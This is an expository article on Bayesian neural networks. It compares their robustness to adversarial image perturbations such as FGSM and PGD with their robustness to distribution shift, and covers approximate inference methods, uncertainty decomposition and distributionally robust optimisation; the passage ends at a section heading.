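# Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Compared with Robustness to Distribution Shift

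## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what can it be robust to?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Given an image, for example, it computes a probability for each possible label. Ordinary training looks for one setting of the weights that fits a collection of labelled examples, and the network uses that setting for every later prediction. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over the weights, and it averages the predictions of many networks drawn from that distribution. David MacKay and Radford Neal did much of the early work on BNNs in the 1990s. BNNs are appealing because the amount by which the sampled networks' predictions differ indicates how much uncertainty remains after training.

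Researchers have claimed that this averaging makes networks robust to both adversarial examples and distribution shift. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has changed slightly and deliberately to make the network err. Distribution shift occurs when the data a network receives in use differ from its training data without anyone intending harm. Reasonable arguments support both claims, but a good deal of evidence against them has appeared since about 2021.

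### Prior, posterior and average

Write $w$ for all the weights of a network together, and $\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$ for the training set of $n$ inputs and their labels. The prior $p(w)$ is a distribution over weights chosen before any data arrive, most often an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood measures how well a given setting of the weights accounts for the labels:

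$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

In classification, $p(y\mid x,w)$ is the softmax of the network's final scores, a function that turns scores into probabilities summing to one. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have come in:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal{D}\mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}.$$

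For a new input $x$, the BNN's prediction is the Bayesian model average, in which each network counts in proportion to its posterior density:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

The natural point of comparison is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single weight setting with the highest posterior density:

$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_w \big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w) + \log p(w)\big].$$

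*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) uses the MAP estimate to represent ordinary training. The two match closely because the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior is, up to a constant, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which is the "weight decay" that practitioners already add to the training loss. This penalty pulls any weight that doesn't improve the fit towards zero.

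The MAP estimate uses only the peak of the posterior, while the model average uses the whole distribution. The difference can be large, because in a space of many thousands of dimensions, a high peak may contain very little of the total probability. Most of the probability can lie in networks that fit slightly less well but are far more numerous.

### Four ways to approximate the average

Neither integral has a closed form for a neural network. What one computes in practice is an average over $N$ sampled networks, as Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, write it:

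$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y\mid x,w_j).$$

The methods differ in where the $w_j$ come from.

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding without friction over a surface that is lower where the posterior density is higher. Each round gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for the numerical error of the steps. Every step needs the gradient of the loss over the whole training set. As the run gets longer, the distribution of the draws converges to the exact posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 of Google's TPU chips to run HMC for a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each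 draw took 70,248 steps, so three chains of 290 draws each required more than 60 million passes through the training data. Even then the chains had not fully mixed in weight space, though about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard convergence check. HMC is therefore the best available reference for the exact posterior, but its samples are still approximate.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, put the practical limit of full-dataset HMC at a few hundred thousand weights. Recent work stays in that range. *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (2026) uses HMC moves on networks of 61,706 and 96,658 weights. Samplers that estimate each gradient from a small random batch of data can handle much larger networks, but they introduce some bias. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin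 Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, sampled a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights and a vision transformer with 22 million. On CIFAR-10, their averaged ResNet-18 reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for an ensemble of ordinarily trained networks.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, collect larger cases, including an image network with 73 million weights and 218 million sampled weights inside an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 language model. They say sampling now takes about as long as the training run that precedes it, while prediction can require up to 1,000 times as much computation as with a single network. They advocate sampling but concede that nobody can guarantee convergence at these sizes. Many of these samplers start from already trained networks. For example, Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric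 Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, describe their method as exploring the posterior near its local peaks.

**Variational inference (VI)** replaces sampling with optimisation. One picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight (the "mean-field" choice), and looks for the member that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

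The first term increases with fit to the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior. Maximising the sum brings $q$ as close to the posterior as the family permits, which may still not be very close. An independent Gaussian, for example, cannot represent the many peaks and correlations in a neural network's posterior. However, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) finds that VI needs about a hundredth of the arithmetic of an HMC sampler on comparable models.

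VI performed badly on large networks for years, until Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, made it work with an optimiser called IVON. They used it to train a 773-million-weight GPT-2 language model from scratch with nearly the same compute as Adam, the usual optimiser, and got slightly better predictions. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) measures the extra training time at 0.8% to 4.2%. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, used IVON for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on models of 7 billion weights. They drew networks from $q$ to make the model's attempts at a problem more varied during training, not to average predictions.

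Size alone is a poor guide to how Bayesian such a model is. In IVON, the standard deviation of a weight is $1/\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}$, where $h$ is an estimate of the loss's curvature, $\delta$ is the weight-decay setting and $\lambda$ is a scale that the user picks. Venkatkrishna and colleagues give $\lambda = 10^9$ as a common value. If $h+\delta$ is 0.1, each weight's standard deviation is 0.0001, so the sampled networks all have nearly the same weights. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) goes up to a 32-billion-weight model, but its distribution covers only eight numbers in each layer that fine-tuning adjusts, and everything else in the network has a single value.

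**Monte Carlo dropout** needs even less computation. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step, and is normally turned off for prediction. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same input through the network several times, and averaging the results. The procedure can be interpreted as a crude form of VI, although, as Shen and colleagues point out, it does not optimise the variational objective directly. It works for networks of any size that can be trained with dropout, and needs only one training run. The variation among the sampled networks depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the designer sets by hand.

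**Deep ensembles** are several networks trained separately from different random starting points, with their predictions averaged equally. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed them in 2017 as a non-Bayesian method. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls them the de facto gold standard but adds that their lead narrows once the individual networks are calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) notes that computation and memory grow in proportion to the number of networks. For large language models, the usual shortcut is to vary only the small set of weights that fine-tuning adds. According to Samplawski and colleagues, both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout bring only marginal gains in that setting.

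The HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues has the most direct measurement of how closely methods that need less computation match HMC. On the CIFAR-10 test images, they counted how often each method's top label matched HMC's. They also computed the total variation distance between each method's label probabilities and HMC's, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two sets, averaged over images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

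| Method | Same top label as HMC | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the rest | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Best small-batch sampler | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field VI | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One ordinarily trained network | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The supposedly non-Bayesian ensemble comes closer to the Bayesian answer than VI does, but Sommer and Rügamer argue that a deep ensemble is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Both can be true because the table compares predictions on ordinary test images, not distributions over weights. On artificially degraded copies of the same images, agreement with HMC fell to 79.3% for the ensemble and 75.5% for VI, while the HMC chains still matched one another 86.0% of the time. The approximations differ most from HMC on unusual inputs, which are the ones that matter for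 robustness. A result for "Bayesian neural networks" obtained with one of these methods may therefore not hold for another.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An averaged prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The input may be ambiguous in itself, as with a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. That is aleatoric uncertainty. Or the training data may not have settled which weights are right, which is epistemic uncertainty. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, separates the two. It is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when the probability is spread evenly. Feng and colleagues give the standard decomposition, in which the expectations run over networks drawn from the posterior or its approximation:

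$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y\mid x,w)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p(y\mid x,w))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;w)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average of the individual networks' entropies. The difference between them is the mutual information $I(y;w)$ between the label and the weights, which measures how much one would learn about the predicted label by being told which network was right.

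Suppose two networks each assign probabilities to two labels. If one gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other gives (0.01, 0.99), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is only about 0.08 bits, so the aleatoric part of the uncertainty is about 0.08 bits and the epistemic part, which comes from the networks' disagreement, is about 0.92 bits. If both networks instead give (0.5, 0.5), the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic part is zero.

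The averaged prediction alone does not distinguish these cases, which matters because more training data could resolve the disagreement but not the ambiguity. A single network has no epistemic term, because that term measures disagreement between different settings of the weights and a single network has only one. The aleatoric term is the model's estimate of ambiguity, and it can be wrong. A badly trained network can give an uncertain prediction for a clear image or a confident one for an ambiguous image.

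### Adversarial examples

Let $f$ be an ordinary network, $x$ an image with correct label $y$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ looks for the change $\eta$ that does the most damage:

$$\eta^\star = \arg\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\eta),\, y\big).$$

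The norm $\|\eta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. The permitted images form the "$\epsilon$-ball" around $x$, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Any image in the ball that the network misclassifies is an adversarial example. Budgets are small. Wicker and colleagues use 0.1 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 1/255 is a single step of an 8-bit image.

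Finding the exact maximum is hard, so attackers follow the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) pretends that the loss is linear near $x$, so that $\mathcal{L}$ rises by about $\eta^\top \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$. Under that assumption the best choice is to move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big).$$

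The predicted rise is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so hundreds of tiny contributions add up. This is one reason changes a person would hardly notice can flip a label.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

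The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips every pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Runs of 10, 20 or 40 steps are standard. PGD is usually a stronger attack than FGSM because the loss of a real network is not linear. Against a BNN, the natural objective for either attack is the loss of the averaged prediction.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound on the share of images that have no adversarial examples within the budget, because an attack can fail to find examples that exist. The model's gradients may have been useless to the attacker, which is called gradient masking. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because it counts only the images for which there is a proof that no change within the budget alters the correct prediction.

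### Covariate shift, corruption and semantic shift

Distribution shift has no attacker. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays put:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y) = p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y\mid x), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(x,y) = p_{\text{test}}(x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

A common test is to train a network on MNIST's handwritten digits and then have it classify SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, after cropping the photographs and converting them to greyscale. Both datasets have the same ten classes, but the digits look quite different.

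Image corruption is a special case in which a generic transformation degrades test images that were collected exactly as before. The benchmark CIFAR-10-C applies effects such as noise, blur and pixelation to the CIFAR-10 test photographs at five levels of intensity. The definition fits a little loosely, since heavy enough pixelation can destroy the evidence for the label. Izmailov and colleagues say in their covariate-shift paper that their results do not depend on the exact definition.

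Semantic shift occurs when inputs come from classes that the network never trained on. If a network trained on MNIST receives a clothing image from FashionMNIST, none of its ten labels is correct, so it should decline to answer. A common way to do this is selective prediction, which rejects any input whose predictive entropy exceeds a threshold. The kind of shift depends on both the training and test datasets. For example, SVHN is a covariate shift for a network trained on MNIST but a semantic shift for one trained on CIFAR-10.

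### Why averaging was expected to help

Researchers hope BNNs will help with all of these problems because many weight settings fit the training data about equally well. The networks with these settings have to agree near the training examples but can differ further away, just as curves drawn through the same dozen points nearly coincide between the points and fan out beyond them. On an unfamiliar input, the sampled networks should therefore disagree, which should raise the epistemic term and make the averaged prediction cautious where a single network would be confidently wrong. Izmailov and colleagues cite this reasoning, that an out-of-distribution point tends to have many consistent explanations, as the usual motivation for using Bayesian methods under covariate shift.

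Extending this argument to attacks requires the further assumption that adversarial examples are also unfamiliar inputs. Early work on detecting them assumed that they lie off the data manifold, the thin region of input space that real images occupy. If they do, a BNN's uncertainty should reveal them. A simpler hope is that a change tailored to fool one of the networks a BNN averages over will not fool the others.

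Averaging over the posterior most directly provides uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, which is all that semantic shift requires. A corrupted photograph still has a correct label, and averaging networks that disagree recovers it only if their mistakes vary enough to cancel. Robustness to attack is harder still to justify, because the attacker can search the $\epsilon$-ball for a change that makes most of the sampled networks wrong together, and neither the prior nor the training data rules out such a change. This reasoning also applies to the exact posterior. A narrow variational distribution produces nearly identical networks, which disagree little even on unfamiliar inputs.

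## Why is adversarial vulnerability treated as a separate problem from covariate shift?

Adversarial examples and corrupted photographs both differ from the training data but keep the same correct label, and both may cause a network to err. Researchers nevertheless mostly study the two problems separately, with different benchmarks and methods, mainly because an attacker tailors the input to the network. This affects how much harm a small change can do and how to measure that harm.

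### The two objectives

Write $f$ for whatever makes the prediction, which for a BNN is the Bayesian model average. Under covariate shift, one wants a low expected loss on a new distribution of inputs:

$$R_{\text{shift}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{test}}(x),\; y\sim p(y\mid x)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),\, y)\big].$$

Under attack, one wants a low expected worst-case loss over the $\epsilon$-ball around each input:

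$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{train}}}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\eta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

$R_{\text{shift}}$ and $R_{\text{adv}}$ are both averages over images, but $R_{\text{adv}}$ takes the maximum over a ball around each image before averaging. An input that fools the network therefore adds to $R_{\text{shift}}$ in proportion to how often it occurs, whereas one such input anywhere in the ball counts in full toward $R_{\text{adv}}$, even if it would never occur by chance. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme case from earlier work, in which a network misclassified fewer than one in 100 million random test points from an artificial high-dimensional dataset, yet an attacker could reliably find errors.

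The objectives differ in three further ways, which the table lists below the first.

| | Covariate shift | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that counts | Average over the new inputs | Worst case near each input |
| Usual size of the change | Often large | Small, at most $\epsilon$ per pixel |
| Does the change depend on the model? | No | Yes |
| Can one fixed test set measure it? | Yes, for that particular shift | No |

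### Does size separate the two?

In their covariate-shift paper, Izmailov and colleagues call the adversarial robustness of BNNs a related area of study that generally involves "much smaller perturbations". This matches common practice. One of the corruptions they apply to MNIST is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3, while a typical adversarial budget on MNIST is 0.1. But size can't fully explain the separation, because random noise of the adversarial size is usually harmless.

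A linear model shows why. Suppose a classifier computes the score $\sum_i w_i x_i$ from the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Let every weight have the same size $a$, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign, and ignore the fact that brightness cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker does most damage by moving every pixel by 0.1 against the sign of its weight. Each pixel then lowers the score by $0.1a$, for a total of

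$$784 \times 0.1 \times a = 78.4a.$$

Now let a coin toss decide the direction for each pixel. Most of the contributions cancel, and the change in the score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{784} \times 0.1 \times a = 2.8a.$$

Both changes move every pixel by exactly 0.1, so they are the same size in any of the usual norms, but the attack has 28 times the effect, a factor equal to the square root of 784. If an image has a score of $20a$, an attacker can flip its label by moving each pixel by about 0.026. Random signs at the full 0.1 would flip it less than once in 100 billion tries.

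Random noise would have to be 28 times larger than the attack to have the same effect, or about 2.8 per pixel. The Gaussian noise that Izmailov and colleagues used is about that large if measured on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, where it would typically move this score by $84a$. A natural corruption may therefore have to be enormous to do as much damage as a barely visible attack, which is partly why the perturbations in the two literatures differ in size.

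The worst change to the score is $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. Random signs give a standard deviation of $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, the budget times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The ratio of the first to the second ranges from 1, when a single input has all the weight, to the square root of the number of inputs, when all the weights are equal in size. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, the ratio can reach 55.

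A neural network isn't linear, but FGSM relies on the fact that, within a small enough ball, its gradient can be used in place of $w$. In a passage of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, Ian Goodfellow points out that the inputs FGSM produces occupy zero volume in the space of possible inputs. Random sampling would therefore never find one, but an attacker can compute them directly, and they fool most undefended networks with very high probability.

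The definition of an attack doesn't require the change to be small either. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, and they could not find a convincing real application in which the attacker needs the change to be undetectable. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright detector, because viewers will tolerate the cropping.

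They also tested a well-known MNIST defence that withstands changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Changing only the background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, defeated it every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, taking a median of six tries and requiring no knowledge of the weights. Limiting attacks to small changes is a convention that makes the problem easy to state, and attackers have no reason to follow it.

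### Who moves first

Adversarial vulnerability is better distinguished from covariate shift by its dependence on the model than by the size of the change to the input. Gilmer and colleagues frame this distinction in terms of whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker chooses a procedure without using the defender's network, that procedure defines a fixed distribution over inputs, just as fog or a new camera does. The defender can then collect samples from it and train on them, or train a detector to recognise them. If the procedure uses the network's weights, retraining the network changes the inputs it will face, so there is no fixed distribution to learn. Several early detectors of adversarial examples worked only against attacks that ignored the detector. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many of them in 2017 with attacks designed to evade them.

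A fixed test set can measure accuracy under covariate shift but not adversarial robustness, because adversarial images depend on the network being attacked. Under covariate shift, one can draw 10,000 images from $p_{\text{test}}$, label them once, and use them to test every network. If a network classifies 90% of them correctly, the standard error of that figure is about 0.3 percentage points. To measure a network's robust accuracy, one has to attack that network. Images computed against network A come from a distribution that doesn't depend on network B, so B's accuracy on them is its accuracy under another covariate shift.

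A robustness measurement based on an attack is only as good as the attack, and collecting more test images doesn't make up for a weak one. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later turned out to be less robust than first reported. They suggest checking whether a network appears more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker. If it does, the attack has failed, for example by getting stuck at a local optimum, because the more powerful attacker could always copy the weaker one.

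A fixed test set can include the worst case if the attacker has few options. The version of CIFAR-10-C that Izmailov and colleagues used has 18 corruptions at five levels. If an attacker could choose only among these, we could check all 90 versions of each image and use the same 90 for every network. But if the attacker can choose the sign of the change to each pixel, an MNIST digit has $2^{784}$ versions, or about $10^{236}$. Nobody can store or check them all, so the search has to use information from the network under attack.

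### One formula for both

There is a good argument that the separation is nonetheless artificial, because an attack that leaves the labels alone is formally a covariate shift. The construction appears in a proof by Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*. Let $T_f$ be the map that replaces each input with the worst one in its ball:

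$$T_f(x,y) = \arg\max_{\tilde{x}\,:\,\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\tilde{x}),\, y\big).$$

Applying $T_f$ to every pair drawn from the training distribution gives a new distribution, $\hat{p}_f$, and

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat{p}_f}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),\, y)\big].$$

The right-hand side has the same form as $R_{\text{shift}}$ except for the subscript $f$, which indicates that the distribution changes with the model. The argument holds only if no change within the budget alters the true label. Otherwise the attacker could turn a 4 and a 9 into the same ambiguous image, which would also change the relation between input and label.

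Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) takes this idea further. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, start from the problem

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta; Z)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $Z$ for an input with its label, and $\mathcal{P}$ for a set of distributions that the model should be able to handle. They name covariate shift and adversarial attacks among the reasons to solve it. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only $p_{\text{test}}$, the inner quantity is $R_{\text{shift}}$. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution that one can make by moving each input by at most $\epsilon$, it is $R_{\text{adv}}$.

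Usually nobody knows $p_{\text{test}}$ in advance, so $\mathcal{P}$ is a neighbourhood of the training distribution. The most useful measure of distance here is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Its $p$-th version limits the $p$-th power mean of the distances moved. With $p=2$, the attacker has a budget shared across images. Given four images and a budget of 0.1, for instance, the attacker could move one image by 0.2 and leave the other three alone. With $p=\infty$, no image may move by more than $\epsilon$. Staib and Jegelka prove that the worst-case loss equals $R_{\text{adv}}$ when $p=\infty$ and is at least as high for smaller $p$. To keep the labels fixed, Sinha and colleagues treat any change of label as an infinite distance.

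The connection between DRO and adversarial attacks depends on the choice of distance. A neighbourhood in Kullback–Leibler divergence around the training distribution contains only distributions that change how often already possible images occur. Such a distribution can have more 4s and fewer 9s, but it cannot include a slightly altered 4 that had zero probability before. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) accordingly finds close links between adversarial training and Wasserstein DRO, but no strong theoretical connection for the family of divergences that includes Kullback–Leibler.

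The common formula has practical benefits. Sinha and colleagues replace the hard limit on the attacker with a price $\gamma$ per unit of movement cost $c$:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\big\}.$$

If the loss is smooth in the input and $\gamma$ is high enough, the expression in braces has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. With the hard limit and ReLU units, the kinked functions that most networks use, finding the worst case is NP-hard. The price also leads to a guarantee. For any $\gamma \ge 0$ and any radius $\rho$,

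$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(\theta; Z)\big] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta; Z)\big],$$

where $P_0$ is the distribution of the data and $W_c$ is the Wasserstein distance with cost $c$. Apart from a correction for estimating the right-hand side from a finite sample, this bounds the average loss on every distribution within the radius, whether an attacker or the weather produced it. It is a weaker promise than certified accuracy, which concerns individual images. The method takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training. Sinha and colleagues claim only small to moderate amounts of robustness for it, and a network needs smooth units for the inner search to be easy.

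Staib and Jegelka also use the triangle inequality to show when robustness on the training sample extends to new images. If the true distribution lies within $\epsilon_1$ of the training sample, a model that is robust on the sample to a budget of $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$ is also robust to attacks of size $\epsilon_2$ on new images. But in their MNIST experiments, ordinary adversarial training with an iterated attack had a lower error under attack on unseen images than either of their DRO methods. They suggest that the DRO algorithms may not have reached the optimum.

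The shared formula works less well for the shifts on which researchers usually test BNNs. SVHN's house numbers look so unlike handwritten digits that a neighbourhood wide enough to include them would almost certainly also include distributions in which every 4 has become a picture of a 9 but kept the label 4. No classifier can do well on both those distributions and ordinary digits. A narrow neighbourhood suits small attacks but excludes SVHN. Even after training with a single formula, researchers evaluate the model in two ways, by sampling from a given $p_{\text{test}}$ and by searching the ball around each input.

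### How researchers and regulators classify the two

Safety researchers tend to class both problems as robustness and then divide them by intent. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) discuss rare and unusual events, such as the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market conditions, separately from deliberately crafted threats. They encourage work on attacks beyond small norm-bounded changes. They also think it may be possible to unify the two areas, since a system built to withstand adversarial worst cases might also cope better with rare natural ones.

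More recent work keeps the same division. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) describes adversarial and natural robustness as the two usual categories and names a benchmark for each, RobustBench for attacks and WILDS for distribution shift. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolkit with the same two headings. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) also divides the field by intent but adds that distribution shift can occur on either side, since an attacker may cause it on purpose. This last point agrees with the formal argument from DRO.

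Security specialists define the problem in terms of an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other criteria. It explicitly excludes failures that occur without an adversary, so an error caused by fog would fall outside it.

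European law makes a similar distinction. Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in their environment, while Article 15(5) deals with attacks and names adversarial examples (European Commission, *Article 15*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches paragraph 4 to distribution shift and noise and paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness, and identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions. The new start dates for these duties are December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

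Dividing the problems by intent has a weakness, which is that attackers can also exploit natural errors. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and simply submits ordinary inputs until the network gets one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations raise the error rate on ordinary inputs, so they make this attack easier. Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a fraction $q$ of inputs comes from attackers, the overall error rate is

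$$(1-q)\,e_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,e_{\text{attack}}.$$

One defence that Gilmer and colleagues discuss lowers a network's overall error only if $q$ is at least 7.1%.

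## Does averaging over the posterior cancel the gradients that attacks use?

Under idealised conditions, it does. FGSM and PGD both follow a gradient, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If the networks in a BNN respond to the same small change in opposite ways, their gradients can cancel and leave an attacker with no direction to follow. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, offered this as an explanation for earlier experiments in which BNNs had seemed robust. Against a BNN, their version of FGSM uses the sign of the averaged gradient

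$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x,w),\,y)\big],$$

where $f(x,w)$ is the output of the network with weights $w$, and the expectation runs over the posterior. Their main theorem is that, with unlimited training data and unlimited network size, this expectation is zero at almost every point on the data manifold. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, later proved the central step for a narrower class of cases. In both papers, each sampled network may still be easy to attack, and the claimed protection comes entirely from the averaging.

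### Zero loss leaves only orthogonal gradients

Suppose the data lie on a smooth manifold $\mathcal{M}$ inside a $d$-dimensional input space, and a network has zero loss everywhere on $\mathcal{M}$, not only at its training examples. The loss is then constant along $\mathcal{M}$, so any nonzero gradient must be orthogonal to $\mathcal{M}$. If $\mathcal{M}$ had the full dimension $d$ around some input, there would be no orthogonal directions, and a small gradient-based attack on that input would fail. Both papers conclude that, in this limit, such attacks can succeed only where the data have fewer dimensions than the input space, although lower dimension does not guarantee that they succeed.

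For example, suppose the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$ in the plane. The data determine how the output should change when both coordinates rise together, but not how it should change when $x_1$ rises and $x_2$ falls. Images also vary mostly, though not entirely, along relatively few directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculate that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance of MNIST's 784 pixels, and 153 directions for 95%.

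They also show why ordinary training leaves large orthogonal gradients. Gradient descent changes each first-layer weight vector by a combination of training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a linear subspace, these changes do too, and the orthogonal part of each weight vector keeps its random initial value. With $\ell$ orthogonal dimensions and $k$ of the $m$ hidden units active, the orthogonal gradient almost certainly has a length of at least

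$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

If half the units are active and the data occupy 86 of 784 dimensions, this is about 0.47. Melamed and colleagues point out that a large gradient alone doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists, but they prove that one does if there are enough orthogonal dimensions for the number of hidden units. The same direction then works for every input in the subspace, and only the distance moved along it varies.

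The gradient of the squared loss, $2(f(x,w)-y)\nabla_x f(x,w)$, is zero in every direction if the fit is perfect, whether the model is a single network or a BNN. An attacker can still follow the gradient of the output $f$, so the orthogonal gradients of the output are the ones that need to cancel. Bortolussi and colleagues prove their theorem for the output.

### From opposite pairs to a proof

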